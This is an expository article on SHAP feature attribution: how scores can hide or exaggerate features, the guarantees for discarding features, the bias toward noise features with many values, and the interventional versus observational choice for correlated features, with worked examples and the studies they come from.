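To explain (1, 0), suppose first that x₁ becomes known before x₂. Interventional SHAP draws x₂ from the whole data set, where it is 0 half of the time and ±1 the other half. The output is 1 when x₂ is 0 and −3 when x₂ is ±1, so the expected output falls from 0 to −1, and x₁ contributes −1. If x₂ = 0 becomes known first, the expected output stays at 0, because x₁ is as likely to be 1 as −1. Adding x₁ then raises it to 1, so x₁ contributes +1. The score of x₁ is the average of the two contributions, which is 0. By symmetry, it is also 0 at (−1, 0), and at the other two samples all the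 contributions are 0.

The outputs of −3 come from inputs such as (1, 1), which never occur in the data. The set of feature combinations that do occur is called the data support. Training and testing reveal nothing about a model's outputs outside it, but interventional SHAP uses those outputs anyway. Changing the number 4 in the formula changes only these outputs:

| Model | Output on the data | Mean absolute attribution of x₁ | Mean absolute attribution of x₂ |
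|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁(1 − 2x₂²) | x₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁(1 − 4x₂²) | x₁ | 0 | 0.5 |

All three models give the same output for every real sample, so no measure of accuracy on such data can distinguish them. Yet the first model's ranking is the reverse of the third's. In the middle row, partial cancellation halves the bar for x₁, so a model can be misleading even when the cancellation isn't exact.

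Observational SHAP avoids the problem here because it evaluates the model only on combinations of feature values that occur. In all three models, it gives x₁ a mean absolute attribution of 0.5 and x₂ one of 0. However, it has other problems with correlated features.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not estimate how often trained models hide a feature in this way by accident. It can also happen on purpose. Slack and others (2020), whom they cite, used a model's outputs outside the data to make an unfair model look fair.

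### When a zero score is proof

The ring example suggests solving this by also looking at the scores outside the data support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended distribution, which draws each feature independently from its own distribution in the data. The combinations it can produce form the extended support. For the four-point ring, these are all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1.

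Their Theorem 6 states that a feature's interventional SHAP score is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model does not depend on the feature there. The extended support includes every real combination of values, so a feature that scores zero throughout it is also safe to discard on the real data. If every combination occurs in the data, as when the features are independent, zero scores on the data are enough. When they required zero scores over the whole grid, not just on the ring, the linear program could no longer find a counterexample.

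The proof splits the score of feature j into two parts:

φ_j = A_j f − B_j f

Here A_j f is the weighted average of the value function over sets that include feature j, and B_j f is the same average over sets that exclude it. If the score is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal. B_j f does not depend on feature j, because none of its sets include j, so A_j f cannot depend on it either. To conclude the same about f, we need to know that A_j did not remove a dependence on feature j. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that A_j is invertible, meaning that it never turns two different functions into the same one, and that if A_j f does not depend on the feature, neither does f.

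The difficult step is proving invertibility. The set of all features is one of the sets in A_j, and its value function is the model's output itself, so the average includes the original function with a weight of 1/d. The proof uses the theory of Lie algebras to show that the other terms cannot cancel it. This theory deals with operations whose order matters, such as filling in features from dependent data.

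### From exactly zero to nearly zero

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so an analyst needs to know what a small one guarantees. Theorem 11 covers this case for models with outputs between 0 and 1. Suppose that the mean absolute attribution of feature j is at most ε when both the explained inputs and the background rows come from the extended distribution. Then there is a function g that does not use feature j and satisfies

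E*[ (f(X) − g(X))² ] ≤ d²ε

where E* is the average over the extended distribution and d is the number of features. In other words, g reproduces the model's outputs with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

The factor d² comes from inverting A_j. When the features are independent, as they are in the extended distribution, A_j shrinks a function by at most a factor of d, so inverting it enlarges an error by at most a factor of d, or d² after squaring. The bound is therefore d² times the mean squared score. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the scores lie between −1 and 1, so their squares are no larger than their absolute values, and the bound still holds with the mean absolute score in place of the mean squared score.

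### Shuffling the columns

Analysts have samples from the original distribution, not the extended one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a simple way to convert them:

1. Take the data matrix, with one row per sample and one column per feature.
2. Shuffle every column separately, so that each feature keeps its values but loses its connection with the others.
3. Compute SHAP scores for the shuffled rows, with the shuffled rows also serving as the background sample.
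4. Average the absolute scores for each feature.

The procedure does not require retraining the model or changing the SHAP software. Unlike permutation importance, it shuffles all the columns at once and does not require the true outcomes.

In the third model of the four-point example, shuffling raises the mean absolute attribution of x₁ from 0 to 0.5, so the score now shows that the model uses x₁. The score for x₂ stays at 0.5, although the output depends only on x₁ on the real data. A large score on shuffled data therefore doesn't show that the output depends on that feature on real data.

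Theorem 12 extends the guarantee to KernelSHAP, the most widely used method for approximating SHAP values. KernelSHAP draws random sets of features, runs the model with those features present and the rest filled in from background rows, and fits a linear regression to the outputs. The coefficients are the estimated scores. For shuffled data, the bound becomes

d²(ε + η)

where ε is now the mean absolute KernelSHAP score and η is the sampling error, which is how far the averages computed from the sample are from the values they approach as the sample grows. The theorem does not require those values to equal the true SHAP values. It works because KernelSHAP's large-sample scores are also a weighted combination of value functions, in which the set of all features again has a weight of 1/d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work that found η to be small in practice, but they give no formula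 for it.

### How much does the guarantee promise?

For most models, an analyst learns very little from the bound. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the constant 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from them, so predicting 0.5 every time gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25 without using any features. The analyst learns something new from the bound only if d²ε is below 0.25. With ten features, ε has to be below 0.0025, which is a quarter of a percentage point if the output is a probability. The sampling error η has to fit within the same limit.

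The bound is stronger if the analyst stops one step earlier in the proof and uses the mean squared score. The root mean square of the scores then has to be below 1/(2d), while the mean absolute score has to be below 1/(4d²):

| Number of features | Limit for the mean absolute score | Limit for the root mean square |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |
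| 808 | 0.0000004 | 0.0006 |

The last row is the number of features in Mehradfar and colleagues' study of lipid particles. These limits are often too high, because predicting a constant often gives a mean squared error much lower than 0.25. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, always predicting their average gives a mean squared error of 0.01, and with ten features the mean absolute score would have to be below 0.0001.

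For the exclusive-or model, the bound is exact with the mean squared score but four times too large with the mean absolute score. Each bit has a score of ±0.25, so the mean squared score is 0.0625, and multiplying it by d² = 4 gives 0.25, the error of the best function that uses only the other bit. Multiplying the mean absolute score of 0.25 by 4 gives 1. The squared version is also exact for the ten-bit model without x₁₁, and for any other number of bits, so its factor of d² can't be reduced in general.

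Adding a feature that the model ignores increases d, the number of features, but doesn't change the other features' interventional scores. An analyst who knows that a forest of decision trees splits on only 10 of its 808 features can therefore improve the result by using d = 10 instead of d = 808.

The guarantee also holds only on the extended distribution. If a feature's scores there are exactly zero, it is safe to discard on the real data too, but small scores don't guarantee this. Suppose x₁ is a fair bit, and x₂ and x₃ are two copies of a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. The model outputs x₁ if the copies match and 0 if they don't. In the real data they always match, so the output is always x₁, and no function that leaves out x₁ can have a mean squared error below 0.25.

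After shuffling, the copies match in only 1% of rows. The mean absolute attribution of x₁ is then 0.005, and with three features the bound is 9 × 0.005 = 0.045. This is well below 0.25, so the guarantee seems to allow discarding x₁, even though the output on the real data is made up of x₁ alone. On the unshuffled data, the mean absolute attribution of x₁ is 0.335. The score is misleadingly low on the shuffled data here, whereas in the four-point example it was misleadingly low on the original data, so it is worth computing both.

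Bhattacharjee and colleagues presented the paper at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2025, and no published reply or correction seems to have followed. They aim to make the common practice of discarding features with SHAP valid, but they say that better methods exist and do not recommend SHAP as a first choice.

A simpler test replaces feature j in each real row with its value from a randomly chosen row and measures D, the average squared change in the model's output. Averaging the model's output over feature j's values in the data gives a function that does not use the feature, and this function approximates the model on the real data with a mean squared error of at most D. This bound has no factor of d², and it holds for the inputs that the model will receive. Effects cannot cancel, because the test squares each change before averaging. D can exaggerate how much the model needs the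 feature, since some of the altered rows are unrealistic, but D is zero only if the model's outputs on the real data can be reproduced without the feature.

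## Does a high score mean that the feature helps the model predict?

No. A feature can move the output a long way in the wrong direction. Suppose the target is x₁ and the model outputs

f = x₁ + 2z

where z is pure noise. The two variables are independent, average zero, and have a variance of 1 and distributions of the same shape. The SHAP scores are x₁ and 2z, so z ranks first, with twice the mean absolute attribution of x₁. But the model's error on each sample is exactly 2z. Its mean squared error is therefore 4, and removing z from the formula cuts it to 0. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1, so this model is worse than no model at all.

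The scores in this example are exact, so estimation noise doesn't cause the problem. Computing them on new data wouldn't fix it, because the calculation never uses the target and the score of z would still be 2z.

Models usually pick up such noise by overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training data. Some features offer many more chance patterns than others.

### Features with many values

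With 120 samples, a decision tree can split a continuous feature in up to 119 places but a yes-or-no feature in only one. The best of 119 splits will often look useful by luck.

Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, tested how this affects SHAP. The simulated data had 120 samples, a yes-or-no outcome and five predictors, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one version, no predictor was related to the outcome. In another, only the two-category predictor was, and it changed the probability of a positive outcome from 35% to 65%. Loecher fitted a 400-tree random forest 100 times. In both versions, the uninformative predictors with many values had high mean absolute SHAP values, which distorted the ranking in the second version. Impurity importance, which is related to gain, had the same bias in a stronger form.

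More data may not remove the problem quickly. Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, trained XGBoost on up to 5,000 samples with six features, three of them unrelated to the outcome. At 5,000 samples, each unrelated feature still had about 6.6% of the total SHAP importance. When they doubled the noise in the outcome, that share rose to about 10.6%, close to the 11.5% of a feature that did matter. Single decision trees gave the unrelated features almost no importance. Dunn and colleagues work at Interpretable AI and favour one such method, Optimal Trees, but the much older CART did about as well at this sample size.

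Other kinds of model have the same weakness. González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, trained twelve kinds of model to predict which mutated protein fragments from tumours provoke an immune response. The 199 fragments in the data set come from 173 genes, so most genes occur only once. In five kinds of model, three of them linear, the source gene accounted for 68.7% to 81.7% of the total mean absolute SHAP value. When González removed the source gene from the inputs and retrained all twelve, their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for the two classes) fell only from 0.719 to 0.714.

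González then shuffled the genes among the fragments, refitted the models and computed the shares again. In four of the five models, the shuffled column had nearly the same share as the real one, with ratios of real to shuffled between 0.98 and 1.04. The fifth, a support vector machine, had a ratio of 1.45, but González draws no conclusion from it because the results of its shuffled runs varied implausibly little.

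Tree-based models gave the gene at most 3.7%, which seems to contradict Loecher's result. The difference probably comes from the encoding. Loecher's trees could split a many-valued predictor in many places, whereas González turned each gene into its own yes-or-no column. A tree gains little from a split that separates one fragment from the other 198, but a linear model can give every column a weight, even if only one fragment supports it.

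González recommends always reporting this shuffled control for features with many categories in small data sets. The control compares shares of the total attribution, so it works less well for the other features when one feature dominates. In the linear model where the gene had 81.7%, no feature had a clearly larger share than its shuffled version, including the HLA type, the molecule that displays the fragment to immune cells. However, removing the HLA type as well as the gene lowered the average accuracy across the twelve models to 0.629. In the tree-based models, the HLA type's share was 2.3 to 4.3 times its shuffled share.

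Some feature selection tools include a similar comparison. According to *LLpowershap* (Madakkatel and Hyppönen, 2024), BorutaShap adds a shuffled copy of every feature and identifies the features that score higher than every shuffled copy.

### Correcting the scores

*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) warns that SHAP scores on training data can reflect noise the model has learned, and computes them only for periods after the training data. This can help with forests, where a training sample's own outcome helps set the outputs of the leaves it falls into. But Loecher found that avoiding training data was not enough, and proposed a correction that compares two forests.

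The analyst splits the data into two parts and trains a forest on each. Both forests score the samples in the second part, so the scores are in-sample for the forest trained on that part and out-of-sample for the other. If a feature is informative, both forests should learn the same pattern, and their scores for it should agree. If it is noise, each forest learns a different chance pattern. Loecher checked this with 240 samples and a stronger signal, fitting a straight line to predict the out-of-sample scores from the in-sample ones. The line explained 91% of the variation (R² = 0.91) for the informative feature and at most 5% for the others.

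The correction multiplies each feature's in-sample scores by the slope of its line. A feature's slope is the same for every sample, so its bar shrinks by the same factor. A bar of 0.10 with a slope of 0.05 shrinks to 0.005, while a bar of 0.08 with a slope of 0.9 shrinks only to 0.072. The corrected scores no longer add up to the prediction minus the reference output, but Loecher gives a way to rescale them for each prediction so that they do.

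Loecher also trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. For one passenger, the ID had the second-largest score and ticket class had only the fourth-largest. Shuffling the IDs hardly changed the spread of their scores, which is strong evidence that they are noise. After the correction, the ID contributed very little to that passenger's prediction.

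Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, try to reduce the same bias without training a second forest. Features with many values can create leaves with few samples, whose outputs would change a lot if a few more samples arrived. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a few imaginary samples of unknown class, two in these experiments, and calculate how far each SHAP score could move. If n of the N training samples in a leaf are positive, adding m imaginary ones puts the leaf's output between

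n/(N + m) and (n + m)/(N + m)

For a leaf with 4 positives out of 5, adding two imaginary samples gives an output between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on how they are placed. For a leaf with 40 out of 50, the range is 0.77 to 0.81. As long as the trees keep their structure, a SHAP score is a weighted sum of leaf outputs, so it has a range too. The cautious version of the score is the smallest absolute value in that range. The feature's bar is the average of this cautious score over samples.

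Both papers report a test with 2,000 samples and 50 features, each with 2 to 51 possible values. Five of the first ten features determined the outcome. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen informative feature ranks above a randomly chosen uninformative one. For each sample, out-of-bag scores use only the trees trained without that sample.

| Ranking | AUC in Loecher | AUC in Zhu and colleagues |
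|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Loecher's correction | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Out-of-bag SHAP | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Cautious SHAP | not tested | 0.83 |

Loecher's correction came first in one paper and last in the other. Zhu and colleagues ran only five repetitions, against Loecher's 100, and don't report how much the results varied, so the small differences they found could be due to chance. The forests may also have differed, since Loecher allowed leaves with a single sample, while Zhu and colleagues required at least five in their main experiments. Larger leaves reduce overfitting, which would explain the better ordinary scores and leave less for a correction to fix.

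The cautious score measures stability. Zhu and colleagues point out that it does not test whether a pattern holds on unseen data. A model can use a useless feature in a perfectly stable way, as f = x₁ + 2z does with z.

### Measures that use the true outcomes

Permutation importance is the simplest measure of how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. It shuffles that feature's column and records how much the error rises. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) does this on validation data and repeats the shuffle 30 times to see how much the result varies. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) suggests comparing a feature's importance on training and validation data, since a feature that is important only on the training data may be causing the model to overfit.

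In the noise example, shuffling x₁ replaces it with a value x₁′ from another row. The error on a sample becomes x₁ − x₁′ − 2z, and its average square is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so x₁ has an importance of 6 − 4 = 2. Shuffling z leaves the mean squared error at 4, because the shuffled noise has the same distribution as the original. The importance of z is therefore 0. These scores rank x₁ first, but they do not show that z makes the predictions worse.

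Shuffling can also produce unrealistic inputs. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), these inputs make the results misleading when features are correlated and the model is flexible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricting the shuffles.

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) comes from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. It applies Shapley's formula to this value function:

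v(S) = E[ ℓ(f_∅, Y) ] − E[ ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y) ]

Here Y is the true outcome, ℓ is the loss, f_S is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, and f_∅ is its average output. The value of S is how much knowing its features reduces the loss, compared with always predicting the average output.

In the noise example, the mean squared error is 1 with no features, 0 with x₁ alone, 5 with z alone and 4 with both. Whichever feature is added first, adding x₁ reduces the error by 1 and adding z increases it by 4. The SAGE values are therefore 1 for x₁ and −4 for z. They add up to −3 because the model's error is 3 higher than it would be if the model always predicted its own average output.

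Covert and colleagues used negative SAGE values to find corrupted data. They trained a model to predict which customers would respond to a bank's phone campaign, and its loss on validation data was 0.204. When they shifted the month by one in the test data, the loss rose to 0.300 and the month's SAGE value dropped sharply. When they recorded call length in seconds instead of minutes, the loss rose to 0.870, far above the 0.361 of a model that always predicts the base rate, and the problem was also visible in the SAGE value of call length. They classify mean absolute SHAP as not tied to performance, but their experiments compare SAGE only with permutation importance and other measures of predictive power. The results therefore don't show how often rankings by SAGE and by mean absolute SHAP differ in practice.

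For squared error, it is possible to see exactly where the outcomes enter. Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, divide a model's R², the share of the outcome's variance that it explains, among its features. For a single tree, the contribution of feature j is

R²_j = Σ_i [ 2y_i φ_j(x_i) − ψ_j(x_i) ] / Σ_i (y_i − ȳ)²

where y_i is the true outcome, ȳ is the average outcome, φ_j is the ordinary SHAP score and ψ_j is the Shapley value computed for the square of the output. The first term is large when a feature's scores rise and fall with the outcome. The second is a charge for making the outputs larger, whether or not they are right.

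In the noise example, the scores of z are unrelated to the target, so the first term of the formula averages 0. The charge averages 4, so z's contribution is 0 − 4 = −4. For x₁, the first term averages 2 and the charge averages 1, so its contribution is 2 − 1 = 1. Mean absolute attribution uses only φ_j, not the outcome or the charge. The qshap software computes the contributions exactly for boosted trees, without sampling or retraining.

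Another option is to apply SHAP to the model's loss on each sample instead of its output, so that a positive score means the feature increased the error. Madakkatel and Hyppönen point out that absolute values shouldn't be used here, since they would mix features that help with features that harm. In their simulations, noise features had loss-based scores roughly 1.5 to 4 times lower on unseen data than on training data, while the scores of informative features didn't drop this way. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues used loss-based scores to monitor a hospital model that predicts how long procedures will take, and to find which features were making it less accurate over time.

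Loss-based scores also depend on when the averaging over absent features happens. SAGE averages the model's outputs and then computes the loss. This withholds z by setting it to its average of zero, so the score reflects the harm z does. Madakkatel and Hyppönen's definition computes the loss for each filled-in input and then averages the losses. This withholds z by replacing it with random noise that does just as much harm, so z's average score is 0. The table compares the measures when x₁ and z are each +1 or −1 with equal probability.

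| Measure | x₁ | z |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 1 | 2 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE | 1 | −4 |
| Mean loss score, averaging outputs first | −1 | 4 |
| Mean loss score, averaging losses | −2 | 0 |

### Removing features and retraining

All the measures in the table leave the trained model unchanged. An analyst can instead delete a feature and train a new model without it. This tests whether the remaining features can replace the deleted one, as they could replace the source gene in González's data. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) uses the term "drop-column importance" for the resulting change in accuracy. Measuring it requires training one new model per feature, and a feature with a close substitute scores near zero even if the original model uses it heavily.

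The change in accuracy also depends on how well the new training run goes. In the noise example, suppose that each new model is the best possible one. The error is then 0 without z and 1 without x₁, since a model without x₁ can only predict the average. Both errors are lower than the original model's error of 4, so deleting either feature seems to help. Deleting x₁ seems to help only because the new model no longer gives z a harmful weight.

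Researchers also compare whole rankings with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), in which they remove the highest-ranked features, retrain the model and measure its accuracy. The faster the accuracy falls, the better the ranking is supposed to be. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, ran this test on neural networks with five attribution methods: SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, gradient times input and AGOP-IxG. The last is a new variant of gradient times input that filters out directions in which the model's gradients rarely point. To rank the features by each method, Katakam divided every sample's absolute scores by their total and averaged the results over the training data. Katakam then replaced the top 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the features with their training means.

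Each method's score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction removed, where lower is better. The five methods scored between 0.3940 and 0.4005 on the Adult income data, and between 0.3743 and 0.3834 on a data set of credit card defaults. Their order changed between the two data sets, with integrated gradients first on the Adult data and fourth on the credit data.

Katakam concludes that all five methods identify comparably important features, but the test may be too weak to separate good rankings from bad ones. The original network for the Adult data had an accuracy of 81.5%, so if removing features hadn't reduced accuracy, the area would have been 0.5 × 0.815 = 0.4075. The actual areas correspond to an average accuracy of 78.8% to 80.1%. With four of the methods, accuracy rose slightly after the top 5% to 10% of features were removed, probably because the retrained networks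 switched to correlated features. Katakam doesn't report a score for a random ranking, which would have shown how much of the small drop in accuracy was due to the rankings.

### Why an auditor may want the model's mistakes included

Loecher points out that the high scores of many-valued features are a bias only if the analyst wants to learn about the real world. If the analyst wants to understand the forest itself, the high scores are a true effect, because the forest uses those features more.

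Suppose a lender's risk model is f = x₁ + 2z, where z comes from the application number. The lender is accepting or rejecting applicants largely based on an arbitrary number, so an auditor would want to see z at the top of the list. Mean absolute attribution ranks it first, while permutation importance gives it 0. SAGE also reveals the problem, giving z a value of −4, but it requires data on who repaid their loans, which may take years to collect. Mean absolute attribution can be computed on the day the applications arrive.

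SAGE can miss a large influence too. Suppose the model is the same but the true target is x₁ + z, so that z matters but the model gives it twice the correct weight. The prediction is then off by z when z is withheld, and by the same amount in the other direction when z is included. The SAGE value of z is therefore 0, although z moves the output twice as far as x₁ does.

The same distinction affects how researchers judge attribution methods. In one of Katakam's simulations, 15 of the 20 features were noise, and SHAP assigned them 41% of its total attribution. Katakam counts attribution to noise features against a method, but the network may have been responding to those features, since it fitted its training data perfectly and still got about 15% of the test cases wrong. Changing only the noise features and checking whether the network's output changes would show how much of the 41% came from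 SHAP's error and how much from the network's reliance on noise.

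## How do correlated features change the ranking?

When two features carry the same information, a model can use either one or split its weight between them. Its predictions on real data are the same either way, but the ranking by mean absolute attribution can change.

Take three features, A1, A2 and B. A1 and B are independent, average zero and have distributions of the same shape and spread. A2 is an exact copy of A1, such as the same temperature recorded in a second column. Two models use these features differently:

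- Model 1: f = 2·A1 + 1.5·B
- Model 2: f = A1 + A2 + 1.5·B

A2 always equals A1, so the two models give the same output for every real sample. The table shows the mean absolute attributions, in units of the features' average distance from zero.

| Model and method | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, interventional SHAP | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Model 2, interventional SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Model 1, observational SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
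| Model 2, observational SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

With interventional SHAP, A1 ranks first in model 1 and B ranks first in model 2. With observational SHAP, B ranks first in both models, but A2 gets as much credit as A1 even in model 1, which doesn't use A2.

### Where the numbers come from

Let a be the value that A1 and A2 share in one sample, and b the value of B. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. All the means here are zero, so the scores in model 1 are 2a for A1, 0 for A2 and 1.5b for B. In model 2, A1 and A2 each score a, and B still scores 1.5b.

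With observational SHAP, knowing one copy reveals the other. Both models then have the same value function:

v(S) = 2a × [S contains A1 or A2] + 1.5b × [S contains B]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The copy that becomes known first moves the expected output by 2a, and the other copy adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each scores a. B contributes 1.5b in every order.

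More copies split the credit further. With four copies, observational SHAP gives each a mean absolute attribution of 0.5, a third of B's. Interventional SHAP does the same if the model spreads its weight evenly over the copies. The four copies would then rank last, even though the measurement they record has the largest effect on the output.

The copies don't have to be exact. Suppose that the features are normally distributed and that A1 and A2 have a correlation of ρ. In model 1, the observational scores are then 2a₁ − ρa₂ for A1 and ρa₂ for A2, where a₁ and a₂ are their values. The mean absolute attributions are √(4 − 3ρ²) and ρ:

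| Correlation of A1 and A2 | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

A1 falls behind B once the correlation exceeds about 0.76. The interventional scores for this model stay at 2, 0 and 1.5 throughout.

With observational SHAP, averaging over all feature orders splits the credit between A1 and A2. Some applied studies nevertheless assume that SHAP avoids problems with correlated features. *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* calls its SHAP-based comparison of factors "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity" (strong correlation among features) because SHAP averages over all orders.

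### The argument for interventional SHAP

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the main defence of the interventional version. Its first premise is that an explanation of a model should describe how the model's inputs cause its output. Height and weight are correlated in people, but a program receives them as two numbers, and someone could change one without changing the other. The causes of the correlation in the outside world therefore don't matter to the explanation.

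The second premise is that fixing some inputs should leave the distribution of the others alone. If the absent features shifted to match the fixed ones, the score of one feature would include the effects of its correlated neighbours. In the notation of causal inference, where do(·) means setting a variable by hand, this gives

E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

which is the interventional value function.

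Their third premise is that a feature the model ignores should score zero. In their example, the model is f = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are identical fair bits. Observational SHAP gives the unused x₂ a score of +0.25 or −0.25, the same as x₁. Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't break Shapley's rule that a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, because the rule applies to the value function rather than to the model. Learning x₂ changes the observational value function because it reveals x₁.

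They also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, with 1,000 runs each. The interventional scores were closer to the correct answer, which they defined as the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. That formula is itself the interventional score of a linear model, so anyone who rejects the premises has no reason to be persuaded by the tests.

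### The cost of impossible inputs

Interventional SHAP can distinguish models 1 and 2 only because it runs them on inputs that never occur. One such input is A1 = 1, A2 = −1 and B = 0, for which model 1 outputs 2 and model 2 outputs 0.

Many other models also fit the data equally well. Any weights for A1 and A2 that add up to 2 give the same predictions, including

f = 5·A1 − 3·A2 + 1.5·B

The interventional ranking for this model is A1 (5), A2 (3) and B (1.5), although the large effects of A1 and A2 mostly cancel in every real sample. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* objected to such large scores for correlated features as implausible in risk management. The four-point ring example showed that using unrealistic inputs can also hide a feature completely.

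Still, a model's behaviour on impossible inputs can matter later. If A2 comes from a second sensor and that sensor breaks, A2 no longer equals A1, which changes model 2's predictions but not model 1's. An engineer looking for weak points would want the interventional scores, which show this difference.

### Does the choice depend on the purpose?

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) accept that both versions have these drawbacks and argue that the right choice depends on the analyst's goal. In their view, interventional SHAP suits an analyst who wants to explain a particular model, and observational SHAP suits one who wants to learn about the world from the data.

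Their example of being "true to the model" is a lender's logistic regression that predicts the risk of default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their means, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This was guaranteed, because setting a feature of a linear model to its mean subtracts exactly that feature's interventional score from the output. The test still illustrates the practical difference, since a person told to change A2 in model 1 would gain nothing.

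"True to the Model or True to the Data?" illustrates being "true to the data" with a search for genes that affect how a blood cancer responds to drugs. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random and simulated a drug response from the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group, and ranked the genes by average absolute score, once with observational scores and once with interventional scores. Down to each position in the list, the observational ranking contained more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

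In the duplicated-feature example, if A2 is the real cause but the lasso happens to choose A1, interventional SHAP gives A2 an attribution of zero, and the biologist may never test it. Observational SHAP puts both on the list, but it can also give credit to a gene that is only correlated with a cause.

Chen and colleagues found that changing the model worked about as well as changing the scores. They trained an elastic net, which also penalises the squares of the weights. These squares add up to 4 for model 1 (weights 2 and 0) but only 2 for model 2 (weights 1 and 1), so the penalty favours model 2. Interventional SHAP then divides the credit between the features because both have weight in the model. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

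In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left body mass index (BMI) out of the model, but when they included it in the explanation, observational SHAP gave it credit and lowered the scores of the other features. They think this could help detect bias, since a lender's model might use other features as stand-ins for an excluded protected attribute. Interventional SHAP would give that attribute a score of zero, which would correctly show that the model doesn't use it directly but would not reveal the stand-ins.

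### Problems with both versions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that either choice causes problems. They object to interventional SHAP because it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. For example, if an analyst adds a third feature that is the product of the first two, changing one of the three while holding the others fixed almost always produces an impossible input.

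They object to observational SHAP because it requires a separate conditional distribution for every set of features, and because the scores depend on which columns the analyst lists. In an additive model, adding a copy of a feature only splits that feature's credit, but in a model with interactions it can also change the scores of other features. Suppose f = A1·B, with both features averaging zero. If the analyst lists only A1 and B, each gets half of the output. If the analyst also lists A2, a copy of A1, the expected output stays at zero until B and either copy are known, and the feature that completes this pair gets all the credit. B completes the pair unless it is the first of the three to become known, so averaged over all orders, B gets two thirds of the output and each copy gets a sixth. A1 and A2 together now get a third, down from the half that A1 got alone, although the model has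 not changed.

Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree if one included a perfect stand-in for a sensitive attribute and the other left it out. *Asymmetric Shapley values* proposes using causal knowledge to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If A1 is known to be the source of A2, A1 comes before A2 in every order counted. The scores in models 1 and 2 are then 2 for A1, 0 for A2 and 1.5 for B. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes. They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general solution to measuring feature importance.

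More recent papers, such as *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), tend to agree with Chen and colleagues that the two versions answer different questions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses the observational version, whose scores reflect the information a feature carries, even if the feature doesn't appear in the model's formula.

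People may find a version of SHAP easier to understand even though it uses more impossible inputs. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts rated one variant of interventional SHAP as the clearest. This variant draws each absent feature independently, so it breaks the correlations among absent features as well as those between absent and present features.

The interventional version is the better default for ranking what moves a particular model's output, because it gives no credit to features the model ignores. But its ranking of which measurements carry the information can depend on an arbitrary choice made in training.

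### How much do rankings change in practice?

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared rankings from the two ways of filling in absent values. The conditional version drew values from a sample's 20, 50 or 200 nearest neighbours, with distance measured on the features most correlated with the one being scored. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.80 to 0.82 for insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 for Californian house prices. A τ of 0.5 means the two rankings order three quarters of feature pairs the same way. Strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, moved the most. The test used random forests and only 20 predictions per data set, and its scores separate standalone effects from interactions, so the figures may not apply to ordinary SHAP.

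Correlation also affects which model training produces. In boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that if the first tree happens to split on A1 rather than A2, the remaining errors give A1 a slight advantage in later trees. An arbitrary early choice can therefore push the model towards one copy.

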